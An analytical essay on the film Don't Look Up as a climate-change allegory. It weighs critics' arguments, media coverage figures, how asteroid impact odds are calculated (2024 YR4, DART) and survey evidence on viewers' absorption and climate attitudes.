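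Connelly is right about the cause, but his conclusion about daily life is too strong. Warming stops when net CO2 emissions reach zero, regardless of what people have in their kitchens. In Norway, according to the Keough School of Global Affairs' *Don't look up! Look around*, car taxes made most electric models cheaper than similar petrol ones, and Norwegians now prefer them for their price and convenience. This changed daily life, but not radically. Flying and beef are harder to replace, so some habits may have to change more. Connelly could also object to the mines and roads that electric cars need, but that is an objection to consumption in general, and a society could stop warming the planet without resolving it.

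### The cancelled mission

Defenders of the film reply, with good reason, that the comet stops being a mere accident partway through. Nathan J. Robinson makes this argument in Current Affairs' *Critics of “Don’t Look Up” Are Missing the Entire Point* (2021), where he calls the cancelled mission the crucial turning point of the plot.

Nobody is to blame for the comet at first. Orlean's first delay is negligent, but the world still has a decent chance once the rockets launch. When she calls them back so that Isherwell can mine the comet's minerals, she chooses to let it keep coming. She does this for money, and nearly everyone who would die if his untested method failed has no say.

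Orlean and Isherwell did not cause the comet, but they are responsible for the destruction because they abandoned the mission to deflect it in order to profit from its minerals. Connelly mentions corporate greed but gives too little weight to how much of the plot depends on it.

Bill Scher, the politics editor of the Washington Monthly, reads the plot much as Robinson does but likes it much less. By his timing, hardly anyone denies the comet's existence during the first 100 of the film's 138 minutes, and the argument over it then lasts nine minutes. The plan to mine the comet never depended on denial, since it assumes the comet exists. Scher concludes that McKay and Sirota wanted the audience to lump together people who deny climate change and people who hope to profit from solving it.

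That is a fair criticism of the title and the slogans, but the plot may be more accurate. A government can accept the science and still approve oil wells, as Sirota accuses the Democrats of doing. Scher answers that Democrats honestly disagree about how fast to give up fossil fuels without hurting workers. In the film, only people who believe Isherwell's promises have an honest reason to want the mining plan.

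### The people who sell the fuel

The reply best answers the complaint that the film leaves out the fossil fuel industry. Isherwell stops a remedy to make money, and McKay has said he was thinking of oil companies when he wrote that part. The Keough School of Global Affairs also interprets Isherwell as representing the influence of fossil fuel interests.

But those companies also sold the fuel, as well as blocking the remedy. The comet would be on its way even if Isherwell had never been born, whereas most of the warming would not have happened without fossil fuels. The companies also sold something people wanted. Coal and oil have heated homes and paid wages for generations, while Isherwell's minerals never reach anybody, so the benefits in the film are just a sales pitch. McKay comes closest to this when Dibiasky's parents lock her out of the house and her mother explains that they are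 "for the jobs the comet will provide". The line is funny partly because there won't be any jobs. A miner's family in a real coal town has a better argument, because the jobs there are real.

Governments also subsidize fossil fuels. The Keough School puts the world's energy subsidies in 2020 at $634 billion, with about 70% (roughly $440 billion) going to fossil fuels and 20% (roughly $130 billion) to renewable power. The equivalent in the film would be Orlean spending three times as much on pulling the comet closer as on the rockets. Robinson made a similar joke to McKay in a Current Affairs conversation in the last weeks of Biden's presidency. He said that when he heard Kamala Harris call for more fossil fuel production in her debate with Donald Trump, he thought the candidates were competing to get the comet here faster. The joke depends on changing the comet into something people can speed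 up.

The Keough School also objects that McKay blames the government's faults on one selfish president, when the real causes include lobbying, campaign money and the rules that protect both. This is reasonable, but one person can sometimes block action, as the president does when she cancels the mission. The same article blames a single senator, Joe Manchin, for breaking Biden's climate bill, though he agreed to a smaller one that summer.

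### Who gets hurt

McKay's comet kills the rich and the poor, in Michigan and in Chile, on the same day. Climate change harms some places more than others. The United States has emitted more greenhouse gas over its history than any other country, but the countries that suffer most from heat and rising water are often poorer ones that have emitted far less.

When Robinson first thought about the comet, he worried that it would hide who causes climate change and how it can be limited. He was glad to find that the billionaire and the president escape, because their ship shows that the super-rich will devise "solutions" that put the risk on other people. The ship does show this, but it divides humanity into a few passengers and everyone else, and most of the inequality in climate change is among everyone else. The ship leaves behind both a family in Ohio and a family in Bangladesh, though the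 Ohio family has burned far more fuel and the Bangladeshi family is more likely to lose its home to the sea.

Harm is also unequal within countries. In *“Don’t Look Up” in 2025*, Christiana Zenner (2025), who teaches theology and ethics at Fordham University, gives the example of Cancer Alley in Louisiana, where petroleum refineries stand close to Black communities. Zenner adds that Native Americans and other colonised peoples have already been through the destruction of their worlds, so catastrophe is neither new to them nor a single event. A comet that ends everyone's world at once cannot represent this history.

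The omission also changes the moral problem. Orlean's voters don't need to be generous to want the comet stopped, because they will die if it isn't. Matthew Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring that climate policy means making changes now to prevent harm that falls largely in the future, on people in other countries. He called this "a genuine problem from hell" and doubted that understanding the science would solve it. McKay satirizes people too distracted or corrupt to look after themselves, but someone who does look after himself may still have little reason to cut his emissions unless he also cares about strangers.

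McKay knows that climate change harms people unequally, and told Hickman that injustice is in some ways what drew him to the subject. Sirota had already conceded that the allegory would leave out this unequal harm. A viewer who knows only the film could still think that the victims of climate change are people like Mindy, with a nice house and good coffee.

### One mission or many remedies

Stopping a comet is a single job that either works or doesn't. Yglesias objects that there is no "fix the climate problem" button that people are refusing to press. People who care about the climate disagree about what to do. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, opposes nuclear power, which produces no carbon, and joined 350 groups in denouncing the idea of "net-zero" emissions. In places that vote for climate action, some people oppose solar panels to preserve historic buildings, or solar plants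 to preserve open land. Scher also cites American disputes over a carbon tax, tradable permits and the Green New Deal, a programme of heavy public spending on clean energy.

Robinson regards the cancelled mission as the comet equivalent of the Green New Deal. But the mission is a single technical operation that the relevant scientists support, and if it succeeds, people give up only the comet's minerals. The Green New Deal would have remade the energy supply of a large country, and sensible people opposed parts of it. The mining plan therefore doesn't answer the objection about remedies, because it leaves viewers with one good plan and one bad one.

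McKay told Hickman that governments could do 60 or 70 easy things, including painting roofs white in the Southwest, putting solar panels on public buildings and banning oil advertisements from television. He told Robinson that the world's failure to act is "not complicated; it's ridiculous". A government's failure to paint roofs may be simple to explain, but replacing a country's boilers is complicated.

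The many remedies for climate change have an advantage over a single comet mission because their benefits add up. By the IPCC's rule, a measure that avoids a billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 30 years prevents a little over a hundredth of a degree of warming (30 × 0.00045°C ≈ 0.014°C). A government that carries out half its list gets about half the benefit, while deflecting a comet half as far as needed might save nobody.

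### Free riders

Economists classify the two problems differently. In the early 1980s Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they paid, by how people's efforts combine. The Richmond Fed uses asteroid defence as an example of a "best-shot" good, where protection depends on the largest single effort, because one successful interception protects everyone. Cutting greenhouse gases is a "summation" good, because protection from warming depends on the sum of all countries' efforts.

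Climate change and a comet differ in who has reason to pay to stop them. Suppose a country bears 4% of the world's climate damage and spends $10 billion on emissions cuts that prevent $50 billion of harm worldwide. The world is $40 billion better off, but the country gets back only $2 billion and ends up $8 billion poorer, so it has a strong incentive to wait for others to act first. If an asteroid were about to kill all its citizens, the same country should be willing to pay for the whole rocket needed to stop it. Resources for the Future imagines a huge asteroid due in 25 years and is confident that someone would raise the money. In a paper on how countries might vote on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman described overcoming free riding on the climate as a challenge of unprecedented proportions.

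McKay has thus picked a threat that countries should find unusually easy to deal with. When the Americans in the film withdraw, Russia, India and China try a mission of their own, somewhat as Hirshleifer's categories would suggest. Black Agenda Report's *Don't Look Up Reflects the Cynicism of Capitalist Decay* complains that they act only once the Americans have cut them out of the mining deal. Their mission then explodes at launch, which solves a problem for McKay, because any allegory in which one country can save everybody must explain why no other country does.

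The mining plan shows how money can corrupt a government that would otherwise have acted, but not why an honest government might also do too little. Even if voters removed every leader like Orlean, they would still have to decide how much to spend on limiting climate change when most of the benefit goes to other countries.

### The public in the film

Most people in the film are spectators. They watch television, share jokes about Dibiasky, answer polls and cheer at rallies, and the scientists treat them as an audience that needs better information. The campaign to look up consists largely of a slogan and a concert. McKay gives his public very little chance to organise, question the experts or Isherwell, or come up with its own ideas. Dibiasky starts a riot by telling the customers of a bar about the mining plan, but nothing comes of it. Mindy asks her sarcastically whether she'd like an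 online petition, some picket signs or the overthrow of the government.

Scher finds it odd that when Orlean's supporters finally see the comet and turn on her, the scientists go home to Michigan instead of using the revolt to demand a nuclear strike. It was probably too late by then, since the rockets would have needed months, and Mindy had already wasted a better opportunity during the riot.

Robinson defends McKay against the charge that he despises ordinary people. Robinson thinks the film is about an America that was ready to come together and that powerful people betrayed. Much in the film supports this, as the crowds are furious each time they learn the truth. But the film's ordinary people, even if they are decent and betrayed, do nothing except react. Black Agenda Report criticises the film from the left, saying that McKay pushes movement politics to the margins. It credits social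 movements with winning Social Security, Medicare and the right to form a union.

His own politics are quite different. In December 2021 he told The New Republic that it was time for rigorous nonviolent resistance, with people chaining themselves to refinery gates and the doors of Chevron's headquarters. He hoped parents, grandparents and priests would join in, as they had in the civil rights movement. In the film, no one protests this way at Isherwell's launch site.

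A writer at ZNetwork thinks left-wing reviewers who wanted a full account of the system are criticising McKay for not making a different film. That seems right about causes, since few comedies could explain campaign finance. The argument is a weaker defence of the film's passive crowds, because McKay could have shown a blockade in one scene. In These Times mentions a main criticism of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, that it alarmed people and then left them with efficient light bulbs and hybrid cars. McKay's film doesn't give its characters even small steps like these to take.

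### What the mining plan stands for

Viewers who accept that the mining plan is about climate policy disagree about which policy. Hiscott connected it to carbon capture and storage, which catches CO2 before it leaves a plant's chimney and buries it. She wrote that such projects store a tiny fraction of the world's emissions and have repeatedly missed their targets, though the technique could be an essential part of a long-term strategy. The Climate Council, an Australian campaign group, compared Isherwell's scheme with the Australian government's reliance on carbon capture, and said that no project anywhere had been on time, on budget and up to its target. Hassett (2022), in *Spoiler Alert*, interpreted the plan more broadly as representing the fossil fuel interests that obstruct clear solutions such as renewable energy.

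Robinson's candidate is geoengineering. The best-known form would reflect some sunlight back into space, which would cool the planet without removing any CO2. Research from 2020, discussed in a Common Dreams article (2022), found that this would lower temperatures but change rain, floods and droughts around the world. Joanna Haigh, an emeritus professor at Imperial College London, said of the results that the method could "in no sense be viewed as a sensible rescue plan". Scher isn't convinced that McKay and Sirota had geoengineering in mind. He thinks Isherwell looks like Bill Gates, who invests in clean energy companies and believes this does more good than campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares.

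Carbon capture is the closest match to Isherwell's plan. He wants to keep the dangerous object because it is valuable, and promises that a machine will take care of the danger. An oil company does much the same when it promises to bury its emissions so that it can keep using its reserves. Geoengineering also resembles the plan, since a few people would be taking a risk with everyone's weather. Gates is the worst match, because funding better batteries doesn't require anyone to abandon another solution, as Isherwell's plan did when the rockets were called back.

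McKay wants a vast programme of carbon removal, which takes out CO2 already in the air or the sea, and he compared its scale to the Manhattan Project "times a million". He has suggested $500 billion for research and praised Equatic, a Los Angeles company that draws CO2 out of seawater. But when people tell him that innovation will solve climate change, he asks when it will do so. He also thinks that governments will have to nationalise the oil companies and that the world must quickly cut its use of fossil fuels.

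This is consistent, since McKay wants carbon removal in addition to deep cuts in emissions, not in place of them. But he left that distinction out of the film, where the only people with a new technology are fools and swindlers. Yglesias, who agrees with him about carbon removal, points out that many environmental groups attacked Biden's climate plan for allowing it. Those groups could watch *Don't Look Up* and conclude that McKay agrees with them.

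### How the film looked by 2025

Looking back on the film, Robinson and McKay agreed that reality had turned out worse. Orlean at least launches something, and McKay exaggerated when he said he saw not "the slightest indication" of that in real life. Congress had passed a large climate law in 2022, and McKay himself had told Hickman a few months earlier that China was far ahead of the United States. He also wanted to know why Biden, with no election left to lose, would not declare a climate emergency. On 20 January 2025 the new president, Donald Trump, declared an energy emergency instead, to drill for more oil and gas.

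Zenner wrote that March that she had taken the film for an absurd allegory in 2021 but now saw it as an accurate prediction. She was thinking of the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had government contracts and plans for Mars, had gained access to federal payroll data, and appeared at press conferences in the Oval Office. The likeness to Isherwell is striking, though McKay had based the character partly on such people. It also concerns how a billionaire deals with a president, and does little to show whether a comet is a good stand-in for a warming climate.

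Her list of what McKay left out is more relevant to that question. She thinks he suggests few ways forward and tells the story from the point of view of people like himself, when many writers of colour, including Octavia Butler, had been imagining such futures for decades. She also thinks he leaves out the places where extraction happens. The rare earths Isherwell wants are on a comet where nobody lives, whereas most mines and oil wells have people living nearby.

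## How realistic is the film's picture of ignored scientists?

Many climate scientists recognised themselves in the film's two astronomers. In an essay reprinted by the Irish Examiner, Peter Kalmus called *Don't Look Up* the most accurate film he had seen about society's failure to respond to climate breakdown. He wrote that the scenes in which Mindy hyperventilates in a bathroom and Dibiasky screams on live television show what it feels like to be a climate scientist. He thought his own profession had a harder job than the astronomers, because climate breakdown is slower and less visible than a comet.

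Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Penn State University, watched the film with his family. In Living on Earth's *“Don't Look Up” and the Absurdity of Climate Inaction* (2022), he recalls his daughter saying, about half an hour in, that DiCaprio seemed to be basing Mindy on him. He laughed it off until DiCaprio named him in an interview as an inspiration for the part. In *Don't Look Up. But Do See This Film!* (2021), Mann suspected that McKay was using the morning-show hosts' preference for Mindy over the blunter Dibiasky to comment on how the mainstream media treat climate warnings.

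Mann says he has never broken down on air, but George Monbiot, who writes about the environment for the Guardian, has. In *Losing It*, Monbiot (2022) describes bursting into tears on *Good Morning Britain* in November 2021, soon after the Glasgow climate summit, while trying to explain what the world is facing. People on social media called him hysterical, a faker and mentally ill, much as strangers in the film mock Dibiasky.

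Gavin Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, found only parts of the portrayal realistic. He had frozen on live television himself when the American host Lou Dobbs took an interview in a bizarre direction, and he thought Mindy's online arguments with idiots were very real. But he didn't believe that most scientists who talk to the public are one step away from screaming that everyone is doomed. He argued that people speak up to change something, and would have no reason to speak if nothing could be done. Even Dibiasky goes on television because she thinks people could still act.

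These accounts are good evidence of how it feels to warn the public. But they come from people who already spend much of their time arguing in public, and a film with such people as its heroes was likely to please them. Being ignored also feels the same whether or not you are right. A retired engineer who believes sunspots explain global warming, and whose letters no editor will print, could watch Dibiasky on *The Daily Rip* and feel as well understood as Kalmus did.

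### The reviewers

Monbiot thought many journalists disliked the film because it was about them. He wrote that they called it blunt, shrill or smug and would not admit this. Nathan J. Robinson had made a similar case in Current Affairs the month before. He thought some of the reviews could have appeared in the film, and he imagined a character making a satire about the comet that critics would call heavy-handed and the director's worst work yet. Avent, too, wrote that the critical reception felt like an extension of the film.

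*Rolling Stone*'s critic, whom Robinson quotes, begged McKay to stop screaming in our faces, which is close to what the hosts of *The Daily Rip* think of Dibiasky. But this resemblance doesn't show that the critic was wrong. If McKay had made a terrible film about the climate, journalists would have panned it, and Monbiot could have explained their reviews in the same way. Readers therefore can't use his explanation to judge whether the film is good.

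It also assumes that a critic who dislikes the film doesn't care about the danger. But Bramesco and the Grist reviewer objected to the comet because they thought it misrepresented the danger. Journalists may have a motive to dislike a film that mocks them, but Monbiot also has a motive to like it, since its heroine goes through what he went through. A critic's motives are a reason to check her arguments, but they don't show whether those arguments are right.

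In *Science on Screen* (My heart's in Accra, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches about media and democracy at the University of Massachusetts, says that he found the film preachy and smug both times he watched it alone, but much funnier in a cinema with other people laughing. Monbiot would have difficulty explaining the difference, because Zuckerman's politics and profession had not changed between viewings.

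Robinson argues more convincingly that reviewers who found the message obvious had missed half of it. Several of the reviews he quotes take McKay to be saying that people in general are too stupid and distracted to survive, which overlooks the cancelled mission. Anyone can check this against the film and the reviews. Robinson weakens his argument by adding that judging the film's quality at all misses the point. Quality matters because a satirist who wants to change how people behave has to make something good enough to hold their attention.

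### How much news the climate gets

Monbiot's complaint about the news itself is easier to test, because Media Matters, a left-leaning American press monitor, counts the minutes that the big television networks spend on climate change. Its report *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2021* gives a total of 1,316 minutes for the year of the film's release, or about 1% of the networks' news programming. By 2025 the total had fallen 62% to 505 minutes, according to *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*. Morning shows, the kind McKay mocks most, supplied 346 of those minutes. Only seven climate scientists appeared in the networks' climate coverage that year. Over two days of the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, 2 of 59 segments about the fires mentioned the climate.

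News websites show a similar decline. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reprints a count by FAIR, another left-leaning monitor, of American online stories containing the phrase "climate change". These made up 2.4% of all stories in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026. The count misses climate stories that don't use the phrase, such as some about heat pumps. The share peaked at 3.4% in October 2021, shortly before McKay released his satire of an indifferent press. Worldwide, coverage in 2025 was 38% below its 2021 peak, according to MeCCO, a monitoring project at the University of Colorado Boulder.

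Nobody knows what share of the news climate change should get. A century of warming shouldn't dominate coverage the way a comet due in six months should. But climate coverage fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2025, even though 2025 was the third-warmest year on record. McKay is right that editors clearly don't allot space by the size of the danger.

News editors have less silly reasons for neglecting climate change than the film gives them. In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), Max Boykoff, who leads the monitoring project, blames shrinking newsrooms, the flood of news from the Trump administration, and a sense among editors that readers are tired of the subject. In Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026), which draws on conversations with more than 30 climate journalists, a reporter at one international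 outlet says the outlet has all but stopped covering new climate studies because nobody read the stories, perhaps because readers already know the general picture. The film's *New York Herald* loses interest in the comet for the same reason, and looks contemptible for it. An editor who drops yet another study of warming and runs a story about household heat pumps, which drew a huge audience for the BBC, is harder to condemn.

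McKay has become harsher. He told the Oxford Climate Journalism Network in 2025 that if people keep trusting the BBC, the *New York Times*, the stock market and billionaires, "we will die". He complained that reporters covering the Los Angeles fires asked whether arson or a power line was to blame and left out climate change. He also wants far more alarm in the news, and called the demand for hopeful stories a "poison pill". The Reuters Institute's summary of the event, *'Don't Look Up' director calls for urgency in climate change coverage*, includes an editors' note in brackets that both the *Times* and the BBC publish many climate stories.

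Media Matters' count supports what McKay said about the fires. His advice about alarm conflicts with Covering Climate Now's conclusion that people want to hear how to fix things, not only how bad they are. McKay offered no data for his view, while Covering Climate Now relied on interviews and newsrooms' own audience figures.

Zuckerman thinks McKay's picture of the media is also out of date. It fits the 1980s, when short, calm statements worked well on television and strong feeling counted against a speaker. People who seem unguarded now do well on podcasts and in short videos, and Zuckerman considers a cry of terror a reasonable response to terrifying times. If he is right, the scientist who yells on the film's morning show might lose her place on the program but gain a few million followers online.

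### Which experts to believe

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a more basic complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*. He thought McKay wanted viewers to trust scientists, but he pointed out that viewers would learn nearly the opposite from the plot. The head of NASA announces there is nothing to worry about. Nobel laureates who work for Isherwell endorse the mining plan. While Mindy serves the president, he makes commercials telling everyone they are safe. The one scientist who keeps telling the truth has left graduate school and is bagging groceries. Alexander wrote that anyone who took this seriously would conclude that you should believe a person bagging groceries who tells you every scientist in the world is lying.

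He then applied the film's lesson to real life. He was sure he could find a grocery bagger who says climatologists are lying. Officials told Americans Pfizer's vaccine was safe, just as Mindy told them the mining plan was safe, and in both cases a company stood to profit. A viewer who followed the film's reasoning would therefore refuse the vaccine.

Alexander traces the muddle to two stories that progressives like to tell. In one, which he associates with the film *Erin Brockovich*, a lone truth-teller exposes a corporation that has corrupted everyone respectable. In the other, respectable people know the facts and cranks deny them, as with evolution. People sum up both stories as "trust science", although the first is a reason to believe outsiders and the second a reason to believe institutions. McKay tells both at once. He also makes it look easy to decide whom to believe, because by the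 end anybody can see the comet. In most real disputes no such proof appears, and people have to decide before they know who is right.

Many readers replied that Alexander had picked the wrong moral. One saw a film about institutional failure in general. Another asked why it needed a moral at all, when it might just express the frustration of people with bad news to deliver. A commenter called Philosophy Bear thought Alexander had mistaken a left-wing film for a liberal one, since in a left-wing film nearly everyone with power is bad and those closest to money are the worst. Wright (2022), in *Don't Look Down!*, proposed assuming that McKay meant what he showed. If experts in the film mislead the public, perhaps McKay thinks that some experts do. Alexander was partly convinced. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he conceded that nobody in the film states the moral he had attacked, and that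 he mostly disagreed with people who interpreted the film that way, though he couldn't quite prove they existed.

These replies successfully defend McKay, but they don't help a viewer decide whom to believe, because the viewer can know that some experts lie without knowing which ones. Mindy's test is whether Isherwell's method has been peer reviewed. Alexander's commenters laughed at that test, with his approval, because journals have published peer-reviewed studies of homeopathy and ESP.

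A more modest rule is to ask whether people who don't depend on each other, or on the outcome, have checked a claim and got the same answer. The comet warning meets this test because astronomers around the world confirm that the comet will hit. The case for the mining plan fails it because the scientists who vouch for the plan work for Isherwell or for the president he finances. The reassurance from the head of NASA also fails, since she answers to a president who wants the story to go away. Dibiasky's job in a shop is irrelevant to her credibility, which rests on others having repeated the calculation.

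The rule also works for Alexander's own examples. Scientists in rival countries agree that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, and so did scientists at Exxon, who had every reason to want a different answer. Mann told Living on Earth that the company's researchers correctly predicted the rise in carbon dioxide and the warming, even as its publicists attacked climate science. Pfizer had a motive to exaggerate, but regulators with no share in its profits examined its vaccine in dozens of countries.

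It is only a rule of thumb. Independent people can share a mistake, an outsider may not know who is independent, and the rule is little help where well-informed experts disagree, as they do about AI. It also doesn't settle what to do. Schmidt thinks the pandemic showed that people's values enter into every decision, which disproved an old belief that some warnings work like tornado warnings, where everybody wants the same thing and the facts alone decide the response. He thinks the most important influence on how people respond may be whether their leaders take the science seriously.

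### How astronomers calculate the odds

A real astronomer would almost certainly start with a much lower impact probability than Mindy's 99.78%. Telescopes record an object's position against the stars with a small error, so after a few nights many possible orbits around the Sun fit the observations about equally well. A computer projects a large sample of these orbits forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets and checks which ones hit the Earth. The impact probability is the share of sampled orbits that hit, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

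A tiny error in the object's estimated speed grows over the years into a large error in how far along its orbit it will be. On the day of the closest approach, the possible positions therefore form a long, thin line. As a simplified example, suppose the line is 1,275,000 kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth sits somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometres across, so the chance of an impact is

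12,750 ÷ 1,275,000 = 1%.

More observations then rule out both ends of the line, leaving 411,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it. The chance is now 12,750 ÷ 411,000, or 3.1%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. A few more nights of observations cut the line to 150,000 kilometres. The chance rises to 8.5% if the Earth is still on the line and drops to zero if it isn't.

So the odds tend to rise gradually and then collapse. A rise doesn't mean the odds will keep rising, because if astronomers could count on that, they should have announced a higher number at the start. If the odds are calculated correctly, no more than about a third of the objects that reach 1% will later reach 3.1% (1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.32), and only about 3 in 100 of those will hit. To someone who follows only the headlines, the rise and collapse can look like a false alarm that astronomers promoted for weeks.

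### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon worked out that it might hit the Earth in December 2032. The odds passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations' space office its first formal warning, under a procedure more than ten years old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The odds peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, a figure also given in The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. The asteroid was briefly the most dangerous discovered in 20 years, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Within a week of the peak, new observations had all but ruled out an impact with the Earth.

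Astronomers also got time on the $10 billion James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid's size. Visible light gives only a rough estimate, since a small pale rock can look as bright as a large dark one. The heat a rock gives off is a much better guide. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that Webb's infrared measurements put the asteroid at 60 metres across, big enough to wreck a city.

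By then the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon instead, but it was fading from view and astronomers expected to lose it until 2028. An international team identified two narrow opportunities for Webb to see it in February 2026. *Webb observations confirm safe lunar pass for asteroid 2024 YR4* (Oxford, 2026) says they used the observatory director's discretionary time. NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid will pass 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface on 22 December 2032. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives the distance as 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. The difference is about the Moon's radius, so the second figure is presumably measured from its centre. The astronomers also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

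Nobody ignored the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers warned the United Nations of a 1% chance that it would destroy a city eight years later, and they got time to observe it on one of the world's most sought-after telescopes. President Orlean's line, "Sit tight and assess", was close to the right policy for this asteroid. With odds of 3.1% and eight years to go, the most useful thing anyone could do was point more telescopes at it. The line is ridiculous in the film because the odds of impact are 99.78% and the comet is six months away.

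### Deflecting one

If the odds of an impact had kept rising, assessing the threat would not have been enough. According to Scientific American, planetary defence experts thought even eight years was too short to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4. Waiting to observe it again in 2028 would have left four years.

NASA tested the method in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft, at about 6 kilometres per second, into Dimorphos, an asteroid some 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The crash cut 32 minutes from Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds.

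The test also shows why early warning matters. The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. By simple multiplication, a change of that size moves an asteroid 43 kilometres in six months and about 850 kilometres in ten years. The ten-year figure would be rather larger in practice, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. McKay's comet, at nine kilometres across, has nearly 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would hardly change its speed.

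Nuclear weapons would push harder, though perhaps not hard enough. The planetary defence paper based on the film found that they could work in theory. John Schilling, who had given a conference presentation on the subject, told Alexander's readers that nobody could realistically stop a large comet with a year's notice or less. He thought a global effort could divert one 10 kilometres wide given five years. He estimated that McKay's scenario would require at least 1,100 warheads, each on its own Falcon Heavy or equivalent rocket, with three months to prepare them all. Amy Mainzer, the film's science adviser, had asked McKay for more time before the impact because a suitable spacecraft would take four or five years to build. He refused, saying it would be like making *Jaws* with the shark attacks spread over 14 years. McKay is thus more optimistic about engineers than about politicians. The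 first mission in his film has an 81% chance of success, but a real one would probably fail even if the president wanted it to succeed.

Governments do spend money on planetary defence. DART cost about $325 million, and in 2022 NASA committed about $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids and comets and is due to launch by June 2028. These sums are tiny beside the hundreds of billions that governments and companies spent on Y2K. Still, it is striking that politicians have paid anything, since Schilling estimates that a 10-kilometre comet hits the Earth about once in 100 million years.

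### An easy test

None of this shows what would happen in McKay's story. 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city at worst, and Dimorphos was never a threat to anyone. Nobody lost money when Webb observed an asteroid, and no company had a reason like Isherwell's to stop a mission. Mann and Robinson are both guessing about how people would respond. Mann would like to think that Republicans and Democrats would unite against a real comet, while Robinson can imagine mainstream economists calling it irrational to destroy so much economic value.

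Tornadoes may be a better test, because they are sudden, visible and deadly, and taking shelter is disruptive. In a comment on Schmidt's post, John Pollack, a former forecaster for the American weather service, described the many people, nearly all men, who sent in videos of approaching tornadoes. He thought he could have made a full-length film of the ones that begin with "Honey, take the kids to the basement." A few of the men were killed, though their videos survived. Other people trusted a hill or a river to divert the storm. Some wanted no warning until forecasters had confirmed damage, because a warning would disrupt their day.

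Sometimes an employer has an interest too. Schmidt mentions how some companies behaved during the December 2021 tornadoes in Kentucky. Workers at a candle factory there told NBC News that supervisors had threatened to sack anyone who went home. The company denied this. Pollack doesn't say how many people ignored his warnings, and in his best story the wife and children presumably did go down to the basement.

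## Did the film change what viewers thought about climate change?

Several reviewers predicted that *Don't Look Up* would put off the people it most needed to persuade. The Guardian's Bramesco wrote that McKay's air of superiority would "drive away any partisans who still need to be won over". David Rooney of the Hollywood Reporter called the film "insufferably smug". Time's film reviewer thought its smugness helped explain why so many people on the right feel contempt for liberals. According to The Arts Fuse's review, nearly every hostile review uses the word "smug", and it appears in the headline of SlashFilm's review.

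If Bramesco is right, Republicans who watched the film should support climate action less than they otherwise would have, which researchers can check. In *End of the Liberal Ego*, the historian Robin Averbeck quotes many of the hostile reviews and doubts that anyone who took offence would ever have taken up the cause. Averbeck expects such a film to work on people, most of them young, who haven't yet committed to a political position. A researcher in environmental communication similarly predicted in The Conversation that the film would hardly move firm sceptics or committed activists, and that its best chance was with people who are concerned about the climate but not alarmed, who make up most of the American public.

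### Absorbed viewers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, a 2025 paper in Politics & Policy by Merry and Payne, two political scientists at the University of Louisville. They used a survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022 to compare people who had seen the film with people who hadn't, and asked the viewers how absorbed they had been. Among both Democrats and Republicans, deeply absorbed viewers held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

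Researchers call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". The viewer pictures the events, feels for the characters and briefly forgets her surroundings. In theory, this leaves her less able to argue with the story, so her opinions may change.

Merry and Payne's earlier analysis of the survey is a chapter of Buckley, Clayton and colleagues (2023), *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion*. In that analysis, 23% of respondents had seen the film, which would be about 470 of the 2,045. Viewers rated their agreement with three statements, one of which was "I was mentally involved in the film while I was watching it". Merry and Payne averaged each viewer's ratings into a score from 1 to 5, and counted 4 and above as high absorption and 3 up to 4 as moderate. All respondents, whether or not they had seen the film, also answered 11 questions about climate change: four on worry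 and harm, one on motivation, three on government policy, and three on whether action could do any good.

Highly absorbed viewers were more concerned than non-viewers, more motivated to act, more in favour of government action and more confident that they could do something. They were no more likely to think that cutting their own emissions would make a difference, or that climate change can be stopped. The chapter shows the size of these gaps only as points on charts.

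Moderately absorbed viewers, however, were less motivated than people who had never seen the film. They were also less confident that they could do anything, and less likely to think that cutting their own emissions would help. Merry and Payne suggest that viewers must reach a threshold of absorption before the film persuades them, because less absorbed viewers can still argue with it in their heads. The table shows which viewers were likely to reach that threshold. The numbers of people are estimates based on the percentages.

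| Viewers' party | Share of viewers | People, roughly | Average absorption (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 26.1% | 123 | 4.08 |
| Weak Democrat | 18.0% | 85 | 3.84 |
| Leaning Democratic | 1.8% | 8 | 4.26 |
| Independent | 25.5% | 120 | 3.75 |
| Leaning Republican | 6.9% | 32 | 3.43 |
| Weak Republican | 9.4% | 44 | 3.37 |
| Strong Republican | 11.1% | 52 | 3.60 |

On average, independents and each Republican group were moderately absorbed in the film, though some people in those groups were highly absorbed.

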